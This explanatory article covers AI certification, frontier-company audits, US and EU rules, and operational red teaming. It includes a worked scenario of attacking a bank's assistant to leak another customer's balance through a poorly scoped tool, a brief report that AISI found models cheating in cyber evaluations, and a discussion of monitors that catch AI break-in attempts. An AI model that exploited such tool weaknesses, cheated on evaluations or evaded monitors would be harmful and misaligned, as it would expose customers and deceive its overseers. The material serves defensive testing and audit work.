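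A result can also go stale while the assistant stays exactly as it was. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, listed occasions for new tests in October 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes changes to the system, such as new tools or additional training for a special field. It also includes outside developments, such as newly discovered ways around safeguards. The certificate's last trigger deals with this second group. It is unusual by the standards of ordinary goods, since nobody re-tests a kettle because someone has invented a new way to misuse kettles. (Locks would be a closer comparison.)

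### Products, management systems and people

A company that advertises itself as "AI certified" may hold a certificate for something other than its product.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. An auditor assessing the bank against it might ask who approves a new model version, whether anyone considered the risks to customers, and what happened after the last complaint. The auditor would use test results mainly to check whether the bank had followed its own procedures and acted on what it found. Because the standard sets no limit on harmful replies, the bank could hold a valid certificate even if its assistant failed the product test above.

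Such a certificate still has some value, because a bank with sound procedures will probably handle its next five releases better than a bank without them, while a product certificate describes only one release. This gives a reason to expect good behaviour from the assistant, but nobody has measured that behaviour. The institutions for this kind of certificate are also still new. UKAS has described a project to develop accreditation for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

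Certifiers can also attest to people's skills. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to raise the quality of firms that check AI systems for others, a market it values at about £1 billion. It compares certifying or registering the individuals who do the checking, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms. The government prefers to start with individuals and considers the market too immature for the other two options. Some certificates of skill in AI assurance already exist, but none comes from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The government plans to begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework, and has left the certification of AI products out of scope.

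The roadmap's objections to certifying processes also apply to certifying products. Certification is static, so a firm that wants to adopt a better method may first have to get it approved. A certificate can also give the impression that experts agree on a method when they don't yet.

### "Certified robustness" is a mathematical guarantee

Machine-learning researchers use "certified" in another sense, which involves no certifier. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and a change too small for a person to notice can make it give a different answer. It is certifiably robust at an input *x*, within a radius *r*, if there is a proof that it gives the same answer for every input *x′* with

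‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

A test can only try some of these inputs. The proof covers all of them.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed a widely used method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They take an image, add random noise to it many times, and use the answer that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer has a probability of at least *p*, which must exceed one half, that answer can't change within the radius

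R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The guaranteed region is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. An attacker who changes every value equally can shift each by only about 0.0017 before leaving the region, which is less than half a step on the 255-step scale computers usually use to store colour values. Rotating the image slightly will often change it by far more, and the proof doesn't cover the result. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout the region. Researchers estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level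 of confidence.

Similar guarantees exist for text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues protect a filter against attackers who append a string of characters to a harmful request. Their method erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a fixed number, and runs the filter on what remains each time. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, the method will also catch that request with any added ending up to that length. The bank could use this method, and a certifier could accept the proof as evidence for a requirement about added endings, but the guarantee does not cover a thief who rewords his request.

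### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk. One main group is systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, marking exams or judging people's creditworthiness. The other is AI in products that already need third-party assessment under EU product law, such as lifts. The bank's assistant probably belongs to neither group while it only answers questions, but it would join the first if the bank let it assess loan applicants.

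The bank would then have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most listed uses, including this one, the Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. ISO calls this a declaration, not a certification, although customers may well take the mark for approval by an outside body.

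The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, must generally use a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) unless it has fully applied recognised European standards. The notified body issues a certificate that lasts at most four years for a listed use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the certificate has not expired. Much as with the bank's updates, the provider of a system that keeps learning after release can describe planned changes in the first assessment, and those changes then don't count as substantial.

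Providers don't have to do any of this yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the European standards were late. These standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into ones an assessor can check. For example, a laboratory can't test for an "appropriate level of accuracy" until somebody has said what level is appropriate for the system.

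The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate such a model for systemic risks, including by attacking it, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The evaluation does not lead to a certificate. The EU AI Act sets no pass mark for it, no notified body reviews the results, and the model gets no CE mark. The provider documents its work, and the European Commission's AI Office can request the documents or evaluate the model itself. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it evaluated its model as the Act requires, but not that the EU has certified the model as safe. A high-risk system built on a general-purpose model, such as a recruitment system, still needs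 its own conformity assessment, which the model provider's evaluations don't replace.

### Can anyone certify a frontier model as safe?

AISI has tested many frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In its October 2024 post, it judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. By November 2024, it had evaluated 16 models. That month, AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* stated more bluntly that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the Institute never endorses a model's safety.

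AISI gave technical reasons for this caution. Users can bring out abilities that testers missed, for instance by training a model further or connecting it to other software. AISI admitted that it was far from able to claim that its tests came close to the limit of what a determined user could achieve. It advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and its experts usually tried each scenario only once. It also had no settled requirement to test against. It hoped eventually to define dangerous capabilities, which would supply the requirement, and to specify in advance which results would show that a model had them, which would supply the decision rule.

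AISI does not appear to have changed its position. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (December 2025) described its findings as evidence for policy, better safeguards and companies' release decisions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents an international network's first guidance for outside evaluators, on matters such as comparable scoring and how to bring out a model's abilities. Certifiers would need this groundwork, but AISI doesn't present it as a route to certificates. No post listed on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces a certificate, and some describe new difficulties. For example, AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability and showed that giving models more computing power changes their measured ability.

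In October 2026, the Institute's role was still to find problems. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to identify risks early and test safeguards. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that the Institute's access to models before release rests on voluntary agreements with developers. It also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. A certifier could hardly work on those terms, because it can't promise regular surveillance of a product if it may lose access to the next version.

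Other objections concern the lack of agreed methods. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that safety institutes in different countries use different assessments, and that some people conclude that such tests can't justify declaring a model safe or unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between the British and American institutes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models and were written for narrow systems. It also finds that developers' newer safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management, or may even undermine it.

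These arguments count against certifying a frontier model as "safe", but they have less force against narrower certificates. ISO's definition requires only that someone state the requirement, so a certifier could attest today that a given version of a model refused at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests under a prescribed procedure. That claim would be true and checkable, but readers could mistake it for a claim that the model is safe. For a model with hundreds of millions of users and thousands of possible uses, the first claim falls far short of the second. The bank's assistant is easier to certify because it has one job, a known set of tools and an owner who can say which replies would do harm.

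### The proposal for approval before release

*Certified Safe* argues for going further, towards a law under which no company could release a frontier model, or in some cases even train one, without a regulator's approval. It calls this approval regulation. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines in this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. The proposal follows the FAA's process closely:

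1. A company that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power for training applies to the regulator. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures. Training can't begin until the regulator authorises it.
2. While training proceeds under supervision, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis. The company plans a set of experiments to show that the model meets each one.
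3. After training, the company carries out the experiments. The regulator verifies them and checks the results against the list.
4. If the model satisfies the whole list, the regulator issues a card with the conditions under which the company may release it and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

As in the bank's case, the requirements exist before the tests. This kind of approval might not count as certification in ISO's sense, because ISO groups regulators that protect the public with buyers and users, and it has no special name for an attestation from that group. The proposal's title uses "certified" as aviation does.

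*Certified Safe* gives several reasons to think that the approach suits frontier AI. Few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few applicants. Companies develop them in similar stages, which makes it practical to set checkpoints. And companies know much more about their models than the public does, a gap that compulsory experiments would narrow. Supervision would begin before training because a company could use a dangerous model internally, or lose it to thieves, without ever releasing it. The paper also cites the safety of American commercial aviation, with only two deaths between 2010 and its own publication in 2024. (In January 2025 a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people.)

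The comparison with aircraft is also the part of the proposal most open to attack. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents and a good understanding of why wings break. *Certified Safe* doesn't claim that AI has anything similar. Two of the five main challenges it identifies are writing a specific and complete list of requirements for safe release and devising experiments that reliably demonstrate that each requirement is met. The others are companies that evade the rules, for example by using an unapproved model internally, a computing threshold that may cover harmless models, and harm to American innovation.

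It therefore calls for an immediate start on better evaluation techniques, a first attempt at specifying when a model is ready for release, and research on detecting and tracking large-scale use of computing power. It also calls for strong whistleblower protection, ways to keep the administrative burden down, a better method than a computing threshold for choosing which models to regulate, and a regulator secure enough to be trusted with companies' secrets, all in place by the time the system starts.

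*Certified Safe* and AISI agree on most of the facts, including that the tests aren't yet good enough to support a certificate of safety. AISI focuses on what its tests can support now, while *Certified Safe* plans a legal system for when better tests exist. The strongest reason to plan early is that new laws and agencies take years to set up, and models may become dangerous sooner. But a regulator that had to decide before the tests were ready would either refuse everything or approve models on weak evidence, and approval would probably make the public trust those models more than it does now.

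A regulator could avoid the trouble METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol by writing a rule for scoring cheating into the certification basis. The rule would make scores consistent, but the regulator would still need a reason to believe that models scoring below the chosen limit are safe to release.

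## Audits of frontier AI companies: who attests to what

Part of the risk from a frontier model comes from how its developer handles it. Employees may start using a new model before testing is complete, thieves may copy it, or a manager may overrule the safety team. Testing the model with prompts does not reveal these problems, but an audit of the company might, because the auditor also examines records, staff and procedures.

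Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a detailed proposal for such audits. They want outside auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which somebody examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. (Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits.)

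### From testing a model to auditing its developer

Suppose a developer has published a rule that no employee may use a new model until the company finishes testing it for dangerous capabilities. A model tester could help with those tests, while an auditor would check whether the company follows the rule.

The auditor's criteria are therefore the rule itself and any applicable law. Brundage and colleagues would add industry best practice, because a company can fully comply with a weak rule. The tester needs access to the model, while the auditor needs the dates of internal releases, the test reports and the chance to question staff. Some of this material is sensitive, so the proposal would let part of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

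Suppose the company gives an auditor a list of 60 internal releases, three of which broke the rule. If she examines 25 at random, she has a 19% chance of missing all three. She can avoid that risk by examining all 60, whereas a model tester can never run every possible conversation. But even checking the whole list won't find a release that the company left off it.

Outsiders can often repeat a published model test, but not an audit of confidential records. They have to rely on the auditor, so her independence matters more than a benchmark author's. She also gives an opinion rather than a score. For example, she might write that the company complied with its rule except in three cases, and explain how serious those were.

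The company should then fix what went wrong, and somebody has to check that it did. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing matters automatically.

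### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor has taken on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company. The list of 60 releases, which is not from the proposal, helps to show how the levels differ.

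**AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. An auditor at this level would probably have to accept the company's list as complete. She could say that a system had certain properties, assuming the company's information was correct. METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research similarly depended on scores OpenAI had supplied.

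**AAL-2** involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The proposal makes it a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, the auditor might compare the list with records of computing use and ask engineers which models they had worked with. If everything matched, she could report finding no sign of unlisted releases, though she would still be assuming that the records were genuine.

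**AAL-3** is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The auditor would take even less for granted than at AAL-2 and would cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. She might, for instance, want computing logs directly from the data centre. Her opinion would deserve more confidence than one at the level below, but it would not rule out skilful deception by the company, which only the top level does.

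**AAL-4**, which is not feasible either, would let the auditor rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. She could then say that the list was complete in every respect that mattered to her conclusion. This standard is very ambitious, since even financial auditors, who have had far longer to develop their methods, offer only reasonable assurance and sometimes miss large frauds.

An audit's assurance level describes how strong the evidence is, not how the company behaves. An AAL-2 audit could provide strong evidence that a developer ignores its own rules. A developer that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" without publishing the conclusion therefore tells its customers very little about its conduct.

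### What American laws and the White House accord ask for

Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, but did not require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

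California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert assessors, which it calls independent verification organisations (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

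| Text | What the assessor states | Object | Criteria | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and a detailed assessment of its internal controls | A large frontier developer | Section 10 of the Act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework | Yes, annually from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No set statement about the AI; an annual summary of the assessor's own standards and methods | An AI system or model and its risks | Metrics and methods that the assessor proposes when it applies to the state | No |
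| California AB 1405 | That the audit followed the Act's rules | The audit itself | The Act's rules of conduct for auditors | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | The company's safeguards | The company's own intentions | No |

None of the four calls for an assessor to state that a model is safe. Illinois comes closest to calling for a verdict on a company, but that verdict concerns compliance.

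The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten subjects, including the protection of unreleased models from theft and the risks of using models internally. The developer sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised, so a developer that makes modest promises can pass.

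The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask to see the report, but the Act allows redactions in their copy too.

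A developer may instead comply with a federal law that Illinois has designated as equivalent. That law must require comparable independent audits, so the voluntary accord would not qualify.

An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. One set would have covered compliance with California law, and a more advanced set would have recognised systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. The enacted version has no such commission. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for judging the assessors, and it must convene working groups to help identify standards. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

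SB 813 doesn't require a recognised organisation to carry out compliance audits, or any company to hire one. CIO Dive summarises the Act as establishing how these organisations can assess AI for compliance with state law, which is easy to misread as a requirement. The Act also requires the agency to state prominently that publishing the criteria does not amount to endorsing any AI system.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs for compliance with state law. A registered auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed AB 1405's rules. The statement attests only to how the audit was conducted, so it would be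 equally valid on a report that found serious failures in the AI.

### When there is an auditor but no yardstick

The accord's outside assessor is to examine "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

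Until they do, "as intended" can produce odd results. Suppose two companies each monitor their models for attempts to break into other computers. Company A designed its monitor to catch at least 50% of attempts, and an auditor finds that it catches 60%. Company B aimed for 95%, and its monitor catches 90%. Only A's monitor operates as intended, although it misses 40% of attempts and B's misses 10%.

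If A had written down its 50% target before the audit, a favourable report would mean that the monitor met that target during the period examined. If A had never set a target, the auditor would have to choose one and disclose it to readers. Without a target from either of them, the report would give only the auditor's expert impression. It might still be useful, because an auditor can identify some faults without a target. For example, if the auditor finds that somebody switched the monitor off in March, the company should want to know why.

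Reports under SB 813 may have a similar weakness. Two recognised organisations could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they used different metrics. The annual summary of methods would help readers see why the organisations disagreed, but not decide which one to believe.

The Illinois Act supplies criteria, but it gives developers some reason to keep their promises vague. A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An auditor's published list of broken promises might persuade a company to write a weaker framework. The fine alone probably won't, because for a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the first penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

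According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord's signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations. A legislature that did so would have to decide what the safeguards should achieve.

### Who should do the assessing?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, published two articles on outside assessment on 15 September 2026. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also stresses that the work is difficult, because evaluations often fail to measure what their designers want, it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

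In a more critical companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built market for assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

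The new state laws give some grounds for these worries. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An auditor could therefore give a developer an excellent report without considering whether its chatbot addicts users or encourages self-harm, both of which Brundage and colleagues include among the harms an audit should cover. In California, SB 813 makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company that paid for a narrow audit could cite it in its defence, although the court could give it little weight.

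Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for professional assessors with demonstrated independence and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an obvious commercial interest in this position, but her main criticism of the accord is sound. It doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with work of very different quality.

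Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She also acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. Evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while auditors know how to examine governance and evidence. She cites an offering that combines both kinds of expertise, from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, an AI insurance and certification company. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, with new tests every quarter.

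Her proposals would help with incompetence and bias, but they do less about scope. If a company asks a fully accredited firm to examine only one filter, customers get a reliable report that covers nothing else. Desai sees this danger and wants reports to state what the assessor excluded, while the Center is concerned about who decides what to exclude.

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government preferred to start by certifying individual assessors, because it considered the AI assurance market too immature for certifying methods or accrediting firms. It counted more than 524 companies in that market, a fairly small share of them specialist third-party firms. It thought the market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI fell. That government left office in 2026, so these plans may not survive.

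California has instead chosen a system similar to accreditation. Under SB 813, a public body recognises organisations that it judges to have the necessary expertise, and it can suspend or end that recognition. The British objection applies here too, because an agency can judge an assessor's methods only if it has some idea of which methods work. The California agency has until 2028 to form one. The UK's choice to certify individuals is easier to carry out, but a certified individual can still work for a firm that needs to please its client.

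### When the company pays

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids either to hold a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. California's SB 813 also forbids payment that depends on the results, but allows fees at reasonable market rates. The state's agency must also consider whether an assessor is free of the client's control and has no operational or management dependence on the client.

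These rules prevent auditors from earning a higher fee for a favourable verdict, but auditors may still hope for future business. The Illinois Act requires an audit every year and doesn't stop the developer from changing auditors, so an auditor who writes a harsh report still gets that year's fee but may lose the next audit to someone more lenient. An auditor may also hope for a job with the client, or may have advised it earlier. Desai gives the example of a firm that examines controls it helped to design.

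AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its digest, the enacted version replaces those fixed periods with a general ban on audits by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair independence. The general ban covers more situations, but it is harder to enforce than a fixed period because people can dispute what is reasonable.

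Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods in both directions. They also propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. This would be stricter than the terms METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post.

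They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. It could punish poor work, for example by revoking an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient.

None of this changes who pays for audits, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models. One possibility is a levy on developers, with a public body choosing the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act, and a legislature could extend such a fee to cover audits. If a public body chose and paid the auditors, they would have no reason to please the company, but they might want to please the public body.

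### What an audit card would disclose

Better rules will take years, and until then readers have to judge the audit reports they get. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of disclosures to accompany each report, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. An audit card would include the reasons for the auditor's choices, the assumptions behind them and the limits of the findings, as well as information on the six features in the table.

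Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 to see how much of this evaluators already disclose. They scored each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

| Feature | What the card would disclose | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The object and purpose of the evaluation, and when its findings expire | 1.25 |
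| How | The procedures and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, with which safeguards on, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the methods, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report could get full marks for independent review by saying it had none and explaining why. Many of the 20 documents are also developers' accounts of their own models, where a section on how the company chose its auditor would look strange. That doesn't apply to the seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and AISI, yet all seven scored zero on integrity. A reader couldn't have learned from these reports whether the testers had conflicts of interest, but the zeros don't mean that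 they did.

An Illinois audit report will have to name the people involved, describe their methods and the kind of information they examined, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Act doesn't require it to state the fee, how the developer chose the auditor, or which changes at the company would make the findings out of date.

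## Operational red teaming: from an adversary's goal to a list of weaknesses

A red team starts from an adversary's goal and looks for any way to reach it, whereas an auditor checks whether a company meets set criteria. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites Wood and Duggan's warning that red teaming "is not an audit". An organisation that treats it as one may learn less about its weaknesses, presumably because staff who expect a verdict have a reason to keep quiet.

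The "red" in red teaming comes from a war game. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems.

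Banks have more experience of red teaming than most organisations. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a common method for red-teaming financial institutions and contrasts it with an ordinary penetration test, which often examines a single system for technical faults. A red team imitates a real attacker's campaign against the whole institution, including its staff and procedures. The ECB stresses that the exercise shows the institution its strengths and weaknesses and does not end in a "pass or fail".

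### Permission and rules

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples hires a red team to attack its assistant. Much of what the team plans to do would probably be a crime without the bank's permission, so the bank signs an authorization before the work starts.

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the American standards agency NIST, recommends a written plan that sets out what the testers may examine, who may do the testing, the practical arrangements, how to handle sensitive data, and what to do if something goes wrong. The plan should also list the systems that the testers must leave alone. If part of the system runs on another organisation's network, that organisation usually has to consent in writing too. The bank's assistant uses a model on the developer's servers, so the bank can't authorise the whole test by itself.

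Security testers call such a document the rules of engagement. Under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, it comes before the test and gives the team authority for defined activities without further permission. The bank's version might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the invented rules of engagement |
|---|---|
| In scope | The assistant's chat window, instructions, filter and balance tool |
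| Out of scope | Real customers' accounts, the payment system and the developer's other services |
| Consent | Signatures from the bank's head of security and from the developer |
| Time | Ten working days |
| Data | Two invented customers with invented balances |
| Contacts | One named person at the bank and a deputy, both reachable at night |
| Stop at once if | The team reaches anything out of scope, a real customer's data appears, or customers lose service |

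Invented customers protect real ones, but if the bank puts them in a separate copy of the assistant, the copy may differ from the live version, and NIST warns that such differences can hide weaknesses. The ECB's method uses live systems for this reason, despite the risk of a crash or a leak, which a small "control team" inside the bank has to manage. Nobody else at the bank knows about the test, so it also shows whether the bank's defenders notice an attack. Secrecy also keeps administrators from tightening their settings before the test and loosening them again afterwards, as they sometimes do when a test is announced.

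The stop rule matters most when the team finds something unexpected, such as traces of a real intruder. NIST recommends that the testers then stop until somebody has dealt with the incident and approved a restart. Often they only need to stop testing the systems involved.

### Choosing an adversary and a goal

The bank's threat model describes a thief who has an ordinary account, two weeks to carry out the attack and no help from inside the bank. He wants to know how much money another customer has, perhaps to choose whom to defraud.

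Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. A team that starts from its favourite attacks may spend days demonstrating one that causes no harm. The harm depends on how people use the system as well as on what the model can do. The same model can do much more damage when a hospital uses it to summarise patients' records than when novelists use it for help with their writing. There is also little point in trying an attack that depends on an ability the model lacks.

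Microsoft's red team also plays people who mean no harm, such as a user in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it deliberately. The bank might therefore add a case in which a customer mistypes an account number and sees a stranger's balance. Red teaming in the strict sense needs an adversary, but the same people can run these tests with the same tools.

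The bank then has to define success. It might count the attack as successful if the team, while logged in as the first invented customer, gets the assistant to reveal the second customer's balance of £4,317.22. The amount is deliberately odd because a language model might make up a figure like £2,000 but is very unlikely to guess £4,317.22.

### Why the search is deliberately uneven

Suppose there are ten general ways to approach the assistant. Nine never work, and each attempt with the tenth has a 2% chance of success. A team that spreads 500 attempts evenly across all ten makes 50 attempts with the tenth, and has a 64% chance of at least one success.

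A good red team would concentrate its attempts on the most promising route instead of spreading them evenly. It might try each route ten times and notice that on one route the assistant named the second customer before refusing to say more. If the team makes its remaining 400 attempts there, its chance of success rises above 99.9%. This is also more realistic than an even search, because a real thief would do the same.

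The drawback of searching unevenly is that the results no longer measure how often the assistant fails. If each team used all 500 attempts on the same assistant, the even search would produce one success on average (0.2%) and the uneven search about eight (1.6%). Neither figure is the rate at which ordinary conversations go wrong or the rate at which thieves would succeed.

Once the balance appears, the team may stop. The bank wanted to know whether this thief could reach this goal, and one working route is enough to show that it's possible. The engineers will also change the assistant in response, which may close other routes or open new ones, so a longer list could soon be out of date. If time allows, it is still worth looking for a second route, because comparing the two may show that they have the same cause, and the thief may find the second even after the bank has closed the first.

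The assistant may therefore have more weaknesses than the one in the report. CSET explains that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none, and calls the results a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions. The team also had only ten days, and a real attacker could take longer.

### From a finding to a repair

After a success, the team first checks that it is real and that somebody else can reproduce it. NIST recommends logging the time, tester, target, tool and exact command for each step. The log also helps the bank distinguish the team's actions from those of a real attacker who strikes in the same week.

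A language model may give different replies to the same prompts. Suppose the team repeats the successful conversation 20 times and the balance appears in three of them. A thief can exploit even an occasional failure by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, he has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Harmful content is harder to assess than a leaked balance. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, and that their severity is fairly easy to judge. When a prompt produces an offensive reply, testers may not know why it happened, how likely it is to recur, or whether everyone would agree that the reply was harmful.

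The severity of the finding depends on what the thief gains and how easily. The balance tool can't move money, which limits the damage. But the finding is still serious, because any customer could use this route from home and banks must keep balances confidential. NIST advises testers to report a critical weakness to the agreed contact immediately instead of saving it for the final report.

The quickest repair, making the filter block the team's exact wording, is probably the worst, because the thief can use other words. NIST recommends looking for the root cause, which here might be that the balance tool looks up any account the model specifies. If the engineers make the tool check who is logged in, the model can no longer use it to reveal another customer's balance, whatever prompt it receives.

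The re-test should cover the original conversation, new approaches to the same goal, and whether customers can still see their own balances. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that repairs can introduce new risks, so they favour repeated rounds of attack and repair. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, and don't expect the system to become unbreakable.

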